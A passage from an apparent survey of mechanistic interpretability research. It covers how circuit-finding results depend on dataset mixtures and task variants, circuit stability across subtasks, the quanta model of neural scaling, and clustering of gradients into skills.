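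Faithfulness itself becomes unreliable on a single prompt, because it divides by the difference between the model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts, which can be tiny. In one of their examples, the model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one, while the circuit scored 0.10. The usual formula gives a faithfulness above 2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher met the same problem on an agreement prompt whose circuit was within 0.27 of perfect faithfulness with 31 edges and missed by about 80 with more. They argue that such extremes usually reflect a small denominator and not a bad circuit. Wu and Barez use a different score:

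NDF = 1 − min(|m(G) − m(C)| / |m(G) − m(G′)|, 1)

Here m(G) is the model's result on the clean prompt, m(G′) is its result on the corrupted prompt, and m(C) is the circuit's result. The score is 1 when the circuit's result matches the model's, and it falls toward 0 as the circuit's result moves above or below the model's. In the example above, the score is 0.

To find a better circuit for a question, they generate nine paraphrases, find a circuit from each of the ten versions, test all ten circuits on the original question, and keep the best. For indirect objects, they use nine other prompts from the dataset instead of paraphrases. On MMLU, circuits chosen this way reached an average score of 0.6 with 1.3 percent of the model's edges, while the ordinary method needed about half the edges to do as well. Averaging the scores over the ten versions did not help.

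The best available explanation of one prompt may therefore come from a different prompt. Part of the improvement is expected from keeping the best of ten noisy attempts, especially since the same score is used to choose the circuit and to report the result. But the ten circuits are not arbitrary. For one randomly chosen indirect-object prompt, Wu and Barez compared them with the circuit for the whole task, at about 500 edges each, and found 66 edges common to all of them. Another 23 were missing only from the circuit found on the original prompt. In a separate test on 32 prompts with gender bias, they switched off gender-related features identified from either the best or the worst circuit for each prompt. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits with the best circuits and 0.23 with the worst, so the score does track something useful. Even so, a single prompt was not a self-contained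 unit, because finding its circuit required a set of similar prompts, and someone had to decide what counted as similar.

### Keeping the task and testing its limits

The remaining option is to keep the task as people define it, find a circuit on some of its prompts, and test how far the circuit generalizes. Nainani and colleagues did this and found a flaw that more prompts from the original templates would not have revealed. The test requires little beyond a circuit and new prompts, but its result depends on which variants the researchers think to try. Repeating a name tests one assumption of the algorithm, while adding a third person or replacing the names with letters tests others.

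A circuit also has to be compared with the full model rather than with the right answer. The original circuit was almost always correct on the DoubleIO prompts, so a test of accuracy alone would have counted S2 hacking as successful generalization. For subject–verb agreement, the most useful next experiment would be to run circuits from each of the two template groups on many prompts from the other and compare the results with the full model's. That would show whether the lack of shared edges affects what the circuits do.

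## Datasets that mix tasks, and variants of one task

Circuit researchers usually average each edge's score over the whole dataset. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined what this averaging does when the examples don't all rely on the same mechanism. They mixed different tasks in a dataset. They also split single tasks into variants and ran each variant's circuit on the others, a transfer test that research on subject–verb agreement mostly lacked.

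### What averaging does to a mixture

Suppose edge a scores 0.9 on half of the examples and 0 on the rest, edge b scores 0 on the first half and 0.9 on the rest, and edge c scores 0.3 on every example. The averages are 0.45 for a and b and 0.3 for c. A researcher who keeps the two edges with the highest averages gets the circuit {a, b}, although no example uses both edges, and loses c, which every example uses. Finding a separate circuit for each half would give {a, c} and {b, c}.

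If 90 percent of the examples use a and 10 percent use b, the averages become 0.81, 0.09 and 0.3. The circuit is then {a, c}, which leaves out b, the rarer mechanism.

Average faithfulness reveals neither problem. If the effects are additive, the three edges together contribute 1.2 on every example. The circuit {a, b} recovers 0.9 of the 1.2, or 75 percent, on every example in the evenly mixed dataset. In the 90/10 dataset, {a, c} has lost a whole mechanism but scores higher, averaging 92.5 percent, because it recovers everything on the common examples and 25 percent on the rare ones.

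### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues looked for this effect in real models using four tasks. Two were indirect object identification and addition ("10 + 50 ="). In sequence completion, the model continues a repeating list of names. In entity binding, it recalls which object goes with which container. If the medicine is in box D and the rose is in box C, for example, it should complete "Box D contains the" with "medicine". For each pair of tasks they built datasets of 600 examples in varying proportions, found a circuit with EAP-IG, kept the top 5 percent of edges, and measured its faithfulness on each task separately. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, arithmetic and entity binding gave these results:

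| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from either task alone fails on the other. The mixed circuit has the same number of edges but works on both tasks, and it does better on entity binding than the circuit made for that task. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two faithfulness scores might conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks.

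The edges, however, suggest that the mixed circuit is mostly a combination of pieces from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28 percent belong to both, 15 percent only to the arithmetic circuit, 55 percent only to the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent to neither. Because all three circuits are the same size, the mixed circuit kept 83 percent of the entity-binding circuit and 43 percent of the arithmetic circuit. Replacing more than half of the arithmetic circuit's edges did not reduce faithfulness on arithmetic. A budget of 5 percent evidently leaves a lot of spare room, which is probably why two mechanisms fit.

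The other pairs behaved similarly under EAP-IG. Across ten combinations of model and task pair, every circuit found on an even mix of the two tasks scored at least 0.46 on both. When single-task circuits were tested on the other task, 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30. In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on the indirect-object task, which is worse than ablating everything, while the mixed circuit scored 0.63 on both tasks. Rai and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated this case by ablating each edge directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients.

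The result was less consistent with EAP, the cruder gradient method, which reproduced it in seven of nine cases. One exception was the pair in the table above. With EAP, Llama's mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it in effect covered only arithmetic. Rai and colleagues therefore say that blending can happen without faithfulness revealing it, not that every mixture causes it.

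The mixed circuits also preserved the rarer task better than the toy example suggests. Rai and colleagues varied the proportions of the two tasks in steps of 10 percent. With EAP-IG in Llama, the mixed circuit was about as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit across the mixed proportions. In GPT-2 small, which has far fewer edges, indirect-object examples had to make up 30 percent of the data before the mixed circuit reached 0.88 of the faithfulness of that task's own circuit, and 40 percent before it was equally faithful. Whether averaging blends mechanisms or erases the rarer one seems to depend heavily on how many edges the researcher keeps.

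### Variants of one task

A single task might also contain a mixture, and one that is easier to average over by accident than a mixture of addition problems and box contents. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of their four tasks. Some make the problem harder, for instance by using three names instead of two. Others change the form of the sentence, or swap one kind of word for another, so that "Mary and John" become "Person X and Person Y". For entity binding, eight of the variants use a list of eight objects in eight boxes and differ only in which position the question is about.

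They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants that differed in one respect, which gave 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Llama and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A transfer failed if the circuit was less faithful on the new variant than that variant's own circuit by more than the measurement noise. To estimate the noise, they resampled a variant's test examples twice and compared the same circuit's faithfulness on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the differences. The median noise estimate was 0.056.

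Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. Of these 136 pairs, 101 came from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

The queried position had some of the largest effects. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the last of the eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, while the circuit found on questions about the first object had only 0.27 on the same questions. The first-object circuit scored 0.80 on its own questions and between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about objects two to seven, so it failed only on the last object. A researcher who found the circuit using only first-object questions and tested it on a few other positions could easily have missed this failure.

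Edge overlap predicted these results poorly. Within each kind of variation, the average overlap between circuits ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. Two random sets of edges would overlap by about 0.026. Circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's examples overlap by only 0.58, so much of the difference between variants could be sampling noise. Llama's circuits for "10 + 50 =" and "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" overlapped by just 0.35, but neither lost more than 0.03 in faithfulness on the other's prompts. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had similar overlaps, from 0.30 to 0.48.

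Those seven pairs are the experiment's strongest evidence for different mechanisms within a task. Each table cell gives the faithfulness of the borrowed circuit, then that of the target variant's own circuit.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B (B's own) | B's circuit on A (A's own) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect objects: names, letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Llama | Indirect objects: names, letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
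| Qwen | Indirect objects: names, letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama | Indirect objects: three people, added filler sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Llama | Entity binding: first position, last position | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Qwen | Entity binding: third position, last position | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | Entity binding: fourth position, last position | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

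The change from names to letters is the most convincing case, because it caused failures in both directions in all three models. Some of the other cases are weaker. Qwen's last-position circuit scores 0.96 on third-position questions, which is a failure under the rule because the third-position circuit scores 1.08. But a score of 1 means matching the full model, so the last-position circuit is the closer match. For the fourth position, the shortfall is 0.059, just above the noise threshold of 0.053.

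The noise estimate also leaves out how much EAP-IG's circuits vary between batches of discovery examples. The real number of pairs with different mechanisms could be smaller than seven. It could also be larger, for the reasons that make one-way transfer hard to interpret.

### What one-way transfer can show

When transfer is one-way, the circuit that fails to transfer is an incomplete explanation of the other variant, but the model could be using either one mechanism or two. In the mixing experiment, Llama's mixed circuit works on pure arithmetic, while the pure arithmetic circuit fails on half of the mixed data. The mixed circuit transfers because it contains two sets of components, not because the tasks share a mechanism. Transfer in both directions doesn't settle the question either, since each circuit might contain parts that the model uses only for the other variant.

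One variant might also use the same mechanism as the other, plus an extra step. A circuit for lists of eight objects would then handle lists of two, but not the reverse.

A more mundane explanation is that some circuits are measured better than others. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for prompts that name the giver first outperformed the circuits found for four other variants of the indirect-object task on their own variants. On passive sentences, for example, it scored 0.85 and the passive circuit scored 0.52. The difference between the two circuits is unlikely to reflect a separate mechanism for passive sentences, because the circuit found without those sentences explains them better.

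The same problem affects name order, which split the GPT-2 small circuits of Franco and colleagues into two clusters. In the transfer test, the circuit for prompts with the giver first scored 0.55 on prompts with the opposite order, almost as high as the 0.59 scored by that order's own circuit. The circuit for the opposite order scored only 0.52 on giver-first prompts, where their own circuit scored 0.85. These results leave open whether the two clusters represent two mechanisms or one mechanism that is easier to measure with one word order.

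Name order provides a natural example of a misleading average, because the usual indirect-object dataset pools both orders. When Rai and colleagues found circuits in GPT-2 small by ablating edges directly, the circuit from pooled examples had a faithfulness of 0.94 on pooled test prompts. It scored only 0.57 on prompts with the indirect object first, while a circuit found on those prompts alone scored 0.87. The pooled score is nearly identical to the 0.95 for the other order, so the prompts with the indirect object first evidently had little weight in it.

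Finally, the test penalizes only shortfalls. In Qwen, the last-position circuit scored 1.22 on first-position questions, where the first-position circuit scored 0.80. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, so the pair behind the drop from 0.93 to 0.27 counts as a one-way case, not one of the seven. The circuit for eight-object lists also passes on two-object lists, where it scored 1.98, almost twice the full model's result. A circuit can do a task well by behaving unlike the model, as the indirect-object circuit did when it kept finding the right name after the model became less reliable.

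### Several mechanisms on one prompt

Transfer tests can suggest that mechanisms differ without showing how. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) gives a more detailed account for entity binding. It found that looking up a bound item by its position in the list, the method models are usually thought to use, works mainly at the two ends of the list.

Their experiments patch activity between two carefully matched prompts. The original lists four people and what each of them loves: Ann (ale), Joe (jam), Pete (pie) and Tim (tea). It then asks what Tim loves, so the answer is tea. The second prompt lists Joe (ale), Ann (pie), Pete (jam) and Tim (tea), and asks what Ann loves, so its answer is pie. They copied the activity at the last word of the second prompt into the original, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. What the model says next depends on what the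 copied activity contains:

- **Position.** In the second prompt, Ann is second in the list. If the activity carries "second", the model looks up the second item in the original and answers "jam".
- **The queried word.** If it carries "Ann", the model finds what Ann loves in the original and answers "ale". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this the lexical mechanism.
- **A pointer to the answer.** If it carries a pointer to the word "pie", the model finds that word in the original and answers "pie". They call this the reflexive mechanism.

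The last result could also mean that the activity already contained the answer. To check, they replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which does not appear in the original prompt. If the activity had contained the answer, the patched model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It answered "cod" only when they patched one layer later, after retrieval.

In lists of 20 groups, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it relied almost entirely on position for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, position alone explained only about 20 percent of its answers. The positional signal was blurred there, so the model often chose an item near the right one. It compensated with the sharper lexical and reflexive signals. Which of these mattered more depended on word order, because information in these models flows only from earlier words to later ones. When the answer comes before the word used in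 the question, as in "The fan is in box E", information about the box cannot reach "fan", so the model relies on the reflexive signal.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summed up the mixture in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate. N is a bell curve centered on i_P, and its width σ depends on the position. Each bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights are fitted to the model's behavior, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary by group. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical probabilities, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the model's. Using only the positional signal, with no spread around i_P, scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every item the same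 probability. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

This supports the finding that circuits for entity binding vary with the queried position, but it doesn't explain the pattern. The first and last items should both rely on the positional mechanism, yet Qwen's first-position circuit fails on the last position while doing reasonably well in the middle. The lists in that experiment were shorter, with 8 pairs instead of 20. A model may also mark "first" and "last" using different components, in which case the circuits would differ even though the mechanism, described in these terms, is the same.

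More importantly, the dataset cannot be divided into a separate group of prompts for each mechanism, because all three signals can act on one prompt, in proportions that change gradually from one position to the next.

Arithmetic is an even clearer case. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a circuit for arithmetic in Llama3-8B with an average faithfulness of 0.96. Most of the important neurons in its MLP blocks followed simple rules. For example, on "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Many such rules add up to the right answer. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. The drop was not larger partly because other rules still supported the answer.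 This one faithful circuit contains many small mechanisms, and several of them operate on each problem.

### Grouping examples before averaging

Rai and colleagues propose adding a step to the usual procedure. Before averaging, the researcher divides the examples into groups that seem to rely on similar mechanisms, and then runs an ordinary discovery method on each group. They call this data-driven circuit discovery and leave open how to form the groups. The version they tested, DCD-Cluster, works as follows:

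1. Score every edge on each example separately with EAP-IG.
2. Turn each example's scores into ones and zeros. The smallest set of edges that accounts for 99 percent of the total absolute score gets ones, and the rest get zeros. This step, called binarization, records which edges mattered but not how much or in which direction.
3. Compress each list, which has between about ten thousand and a million entries, to 20 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA) does this by finding the directions along which the examples differ most.
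4. Sort the examples into K groups with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each example to the nearest group center and then moves the centers to the middle of their groups.
5. Choose K with the gap statistic, which compares how compact the groups are with how compact k-means would make them on random data without any structure.

For comparison, Rai and colleagues divided the same examples at random into the same number of groups of the same sizes. This control is needed because circuits from small random samples also differ from one another, and with enough circuits, there is likely to be one that works well on each test example.

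DCD-Cluster separated mixtures of whole tasks into clusters that each contained examples of only one task, in all three models. In GPT-2 small, it produced three clusters for sequence completion and four for indirect objects. Circuits from the sequence clusters were faithful on sequence prompts but had faithfulness close to zero on nearly all the indirect-object prompts, and the reverse was true of circuits from the indirect-object clusters. Circuits from random groups, which contained both tasks, worked on both. The method clearly succeeded here, although anyone could have separated these tasks by reading the prompts.

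Variants of one task are the more useful test. The gap statistic divided these smaller datasets too finely, typically into 10 groups when there were only two or three variants, so Rai and colleagues set the number of clusters, K, to the number of variants in advance. They still didn't tell the algorithm which example belonged to which variant, and the random control used the same K. But the results show what clustering can recover when the number of groups is already known, and in a real investigation researchers would have to find that out.

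On the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions, DCD-Cluster separated the variants well. All of the indirect-object examples and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent under random assignment. The clusters' circuits were less distinct. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven cases, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups produced this pattern in two of the seven.

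For the other 129 pairs, where circuits transferred in at least one direction, DCD-Cluster did not consistently do better than random groups. Of these pairs, 86 transferred in only one direction, some with large failures in the other, such as the first and last positions in Qwen. The result therefore can't be explained only by pairs that transfer both ways, where there may have been no difference to find. The method worked best where a simple transfer test had already shown the difference.

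Clean clusters were not good evidence of different mechanisms either. In Llama, DCD-Cluster perfectly separated symbolic sums from sums written in words, although the circuits for the two variants are nearly interchangeable. Examples can engage different edges even when the circuits do the same thing.

Some of these limits probably come from the attribution scores. Wu and Barez found that scores for single prompts are noisy, and the clustering can be no better than the scores it uses. Rai and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and present the clusters as hypotheses about which examples belong together. They leave open how to assign a new example to a cluster and what to do with clusters that people can't describe.

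Even a perfect version of the method could divide only the examples it received. Rai and colleagues sampled their variants evenly, so each had a fair chance of forming a cluster, but in ordinary text some wordings are thousands of times more common than others.

### Stability across subtasks

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats variation between circuits as a property of the model worth measuring, rather than as an obstacle to describing the model. Sun argues that because a model has finite capacity, one that learned a separate procedure for each input length would have to fail at some length, whereas one that applied a single procedure to every length could keep working. If so, models with consistent circuits should generalize well.

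Sun avoids deciding which edges belong to a circuit by keeping a score for all of them. The "soft circuit" for a subtask assigns to each edge e the average change in the error measure L when that edge is ablated:

c(e) = E[L(model without e) − L(model)]

To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by these scores and computes Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A model's circuit stability on a task is the average ρ between pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways to divide the task, Sun uses the lowest average.

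The main example is addition in Gemma-2-2B. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and linked subtasks whose soft circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6. They fell into roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length,
- their lengths differ by one digit,
- the first number is longer,
- the second number is longer,
- the second number has a single digit.

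The number of families depends on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and as the threshold approaches 1, each subtask becomes its own family. Most families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. A visualization that didn't use the threshold showed groups similar to the five found at 0.6.

Accuracy differed between the families. Since 3 + 20 and 20 + 3 have the same answer, a model that used this fact should do equally well on both orders. Gemma did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20 percent. Accuracy also declined smoothly within a family and dropped sharply between families. Sun concludes that Gemma does not apply one general method of addition.

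In Sun's second experiment, Microsoft's phi-1.5 evaluated logical expressions with and without parentheses. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, parentheses make no difference to the answer, but the model used significantly different circuits for the two forms, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40 percent. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. The model used different circuits here too, but its accuracy held steady. Sun treats the difference between circuits as a fault in the first case and as appropriate in the second, based on prior knowledge of which expressions a competent reasoner would treat alike.

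The evidence that stability predicts generalization is suggestive but limited. It comes from a few tasks and models, and the link with accuracy is a correlation. Sun didn't test transfer between families, so we don't know whether a circuit from one would work on another. Spearman's ρ also weights every edge equally. Sun's graph of Gemma-2-2B has more than 79,000 edges, and if most of them hardly affect addition, their ranking could be mostly noise and still change ρ.

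Sun accepts that two different soft circuits may implement the same algorithm, and defends counting them as different. A model with duplicate machinery needs a longer description, and learning theory gives weaker generalization guarantees for models with longer descriptions. This is a reasonable argument for preferring simpler models, but it doesn't imply that a particular model with duplicates will make mistakes. In entity binding, the lexical and reflexive mechanisms let models answer correctly about the middle of a list, where position alone would often lead them to a neighboring item.

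In Sun's final experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, a task without obvious subtasks. Sun divided the dataset into five random parts and found that circuits from different parts were more alike when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The random parts didn't differ systematically, and Sun concedes that the experiment in some sense measures the variance of the soft circuits. Step-by-step reasoning may have made the models' processing more consistent, or it may have made the edge scores less noisy.

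## Skills found by clustering gradients

DCD-Cluster and Sun's circuit families divide examples that people had already collected under a task name. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from ordinary text and asked whether a language model's behavior has natural units that researchers could discover rather than choose.

Michaud and colleagues came to this question from scaling laws. When developers enlarge a model or train it on more data, its average loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls smoothly, roughly as a power law. Yet particular abilities often appear suddenly at a certain size. Michaud and colleagues proposed that the smooth curve averages over a huge number of small jumps, each of which occurs when the model learns one more indivisible skill or piece of knowledge. They called these units quanta, after Max Planck's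 assumption that energy comes in discrete chunks.

### Three hypotheses and a power law

The quanta hypothesis has three parts:

1. Predicting text requires a long list of quanta, and a model has either learned a given quantum or not. Its performance depends on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained models learn them in order of usefulness. A larger model learns what a smaller one does, and then continues down the list.
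3. The frequencies with which the quanta help to predict text follow a power law.

If this is right, researchers could understand a model by listing its quanta and explaining each one, without having to decide where one behavior ends and another begins.

The scaling law follows in a few steps. Rank the quanta from the most to the least used, and let the k-th one help on a fraction p_k of tokens:

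p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the fractions add up to 1. They add up to 1 because the derivation assumes that each prediction depends on a single quantum. Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has the average loss

L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

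Replacing the sum with an integral from n to infinity gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

The loss in excess of a is therefore proportional to n^−α. For Pythia, a family of open language models, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083. With that exponent, halving the excess loss takes about 4,200 times as many quanta (2^(1/0.083)).

To connect this to model size, they assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. The number of quanta learned is then proportional to the total number of parameters N, and the excess loss to N^−α. For data, they assume that a model needs at least τ examples of a quantum to learn it. With D training examples, the last quantum it can learn, n, satisfies D · p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The loss falls with the same exponent in training steps if the time needed to learn quantum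 k is proportional to 1/p_k.

In this version, parameters and data limit learning independently, although in practice developers can trade one for the other. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) has since used the quanta argument to motivate a law in which the two together determine how many skills a model learns. But a good fit to a scaling law can't establish that quanta exist, because other theories derive power laws without them, for instance from the geometry of the data.

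### Five hundred parity problems

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on "multitask sparse parity", a dataset built from separate skills. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 random task bits. The active control bit determines which three task bits matter, and the network has to predict whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. The dataset therefore contains 500 small problems, and the i-th occurs with a frequency proportional to i^−1.4, so α is 0.4.

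In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each problem stayed flat for a while during training and then dropped. The networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. Because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly, as a power law. Increasing the network's size or the amount of data had a similar effect, and the network learned each problem only above a rough threshold of size or data.

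The measured exponents matched the theory less well. The time to learn a problem was proportional to p^−0.81 instead of p^−1, and the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates this second exponent, and offers an alternative "Domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another. If each skill takes about equally long, n is proportional to the number of steps and the exponent is α itself, which would be 0.4 here.

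Michaud and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. It shows that discrete skills can produce a smooth scaling law, but the researchers designed the skills to be discrete. The skills may also stay separate in the trained network partly because some problems appear more often than others. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) points out that nothing in a neural network keeps the parity problems separate. It suggests that the problems hardly interact because the weights useful for common problems change much faster than those useful for rare ones, so the network learns in stages.

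### Clustering tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues developed Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) to look for quanta in a language model. QDG clusters samples, each consisting of one token and the text before it.

1. For each sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. The result, gᵢ, has one number per weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the loss on this token.
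2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts.
3. Multiply every pair of normalized gradients together. This gives their cosine similarity, cᵢⱼ, which ranges from −1 to 1.
4. Convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(cᵢⱼ)/π. Gradients in the same direction score 1, perpendicular ones 0.5 and opposite ones 0.
5. Apply spectral clustering. This treats the samples as a network with links as strong as the similarities, computes coordinates that place strongly linked samples close together, and sorts them with k-means into a number of clusters that the researcher has set.

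These gradients measure sensitivity to the model's weights, unlike those in EAP. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so researchers can compare the gradients across unrelated texts.

The argument for clustering gradients is that if two predictions rely on the same module, changing that module's weights should affect both in similar ways. Weights in modules that neither prediction uses should have gradients near zero. Similar gradients would then indicate shared modules. Michaud and colleagues call this a crude proxy. Predictions can have similar gradients without sharing a module, or share a module and still have different gradients.

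Two samples can have similar gradients just because they have the same right answer. The gradient computation starts from the difference between the model's output probabilities and the correct token, then works backward through the layers. Samples with the same correct token therefore start with similar error signals, however the model reached its prediction. QDG leaves out the gradients of the weights that convert tokens into activations and activations into logits, partly because these gradients may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. This only partly helps, because the error signal also shapes the gradients in the remaining layers.

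Most QDG clusters consist of predictions of a single token. Michaud and colleagues read the clusters and judged that the predictions in each cluster usually shared a reason as well. This is a judgment about the texts, the same kind people make when they group prompts under a task name.

Conversely, predictions that share a mechanism can have dissimilar gradients. In induction, one of the best-documented mechanisms in language models, a model continues a passage by copying what followed the same words earlier. Early experiments indicated that QDG had trouble grouping examples of induction, and one likely reason is that induction copies a different token each time. Michaud and colleagues excluded samples that simple induction could solve, both because QDG had trouble grouping them and because they were so common that they might have crowded out other skills.

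### Ten thousand tokens and 400 clusters

QDG takes a lot of computation, so Michaud and colleagues applied it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They selected 10,000 tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text, using only tokens on which the loss was below 0.1 nats, meaning the model gave the right token a probability of more than 90 percent. A model that predicts a token badly may have no mechanism for it, and they expected easy tokens to be more likely to depend on a single quantum.

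The 400 clusters averaged 25 tokens each, and many, though not all, were coherent. The best example contains the next number in various numbered sequences. The correct tokens in this cluster differ, so a shared output can't explain the grouping. In a separate run on a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster contained commas after opening phrases such as "One day", and another contained nouns that had appeared earlier in the story. A third contained only "time" after "Once upon a". Its context and output are always the same, so counting phrases could also have found it.

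These clusters are lists of examples and not yet mechanisms, although later researchers have drawn circuits for clusters of this kind.

The skills this procedure discovers also depend on how many clusters the researcher chooses. Michaud and colleagues set spectral clustering to return 400, and they acknowledge that they had no prior reason to prefer one number over another. A smaller number could merge the numbered sequences with other predictions of numbers, and a larger one could split them by format.

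The choice of tokens matters just as much. Tokens with almost no loss are the most common, but the average loss comes mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits. The clusters therefore describe what a very small model already does well, whereas the scaling law is mostly about what models have yet to learn.

Michaud and colleagues also used the clusters to test the third hypothesis. If cluster sizes reflect how often the model uses each quantum, plotting size against rank on logarithmic scales should give a line with a slope of −(α+1), or about −1.08. They plotted this curve for many numbers of clusters and measured a slope of −1.24 along the outer edge that the curves form together, between ranks 100 and 1,000. They estimate the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

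It would also be compatible with very different predictions. Slopes from −1.04 to −1.44 correspond to values of α from 0.04 to 0.44. Halving the excess loss takes about 34 million times as many quanta if α is 0.04, and about five times as many if α is 0.44.

In a check on the parity network, QDG returned a slope of about −1.1, when the true slope was −1.4. If the same bias affected the language model result, correcting for it would move that result further from the prediction. Word frequencies could also explain the language model's slope, since they follow a power law with a slope near −1. When most clusters consist of a single predicted token, their sizes may reflect how common the tokens are, whether or not the clusters match any skills.

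### When one prediction draws on several skills

Michaud and colleagues also compared the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one particular size, but more typically it dropped at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, they called a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on several. Most tokens appeared to be polygenic.

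This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a sharp drop counts as one quantum and a gradual improvement counts as many. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

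Polygenic tokens are a practical problem for QDG because it puts each token in exactly one cluster. This would also be a poor fit for the mixed signals in entity binding.

Rosser (2026), in *Gradient Atoms*, removes this restriction by allowing an example to belong to several units. The method takes one gradient per document, rescales the gradients so that a few very sensitive directions don't dominate, and compresses each from 2.2 million numbers to 6,800. It then looks for a dictionary of directions, or atoms, from which it can rebuild every gradient:

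gᵢ ≈ αᵢ₁d₁ + αᵢ₂d₂ + … + αᵢₖdₖ

Each d is an atom, and each α (unrelated to the α in the scaling law) is the amount of that atom in document i. A penalty on the amounts keeps most of them at zero, so each document uses only a few atoms.

Rosser applied this to Google's Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of instructions and responses. With 500 atoms and the preferred penalty, the typical atom was active in about 100 documents, or roughly ten atoms per document. Rosser measured an atom's coherence by averaging the cosine similarities between the original gradients of the 20 documents in which it was most active. Only 5 of the 500 atoms had a coherence above 0.5, and 43 were above 0.1. Rosser regards most of the others as noise or overly broad mixtures.

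The five best atoms corresponded to short factual answers, grammar correction, yes/no classification, simple arithmetic and sorting into several categories. They group documents by the kind of response rather than by topic. Among the 50 most coherent atoms, three were for grammar correction and five for code generation, so the dictionary contains units of several sizes and does not establish which size is right. The sparsity penalty also has a large effect. The typical atom was active in about half of all documents when Rosser made the penalty ten times weaker, and no atom was active in any document when it was ten times stronger.

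Rosser also added atoms to the model's weights, or subtracted them, and counted how often the responses to 100 test questions showed the corresponding behavior:

| Behavior | Coherence of the atom | Original model | Highest rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no answers | 0.647 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Code | 0.201 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.111 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
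| Bulleted lists | 0.103 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.103 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

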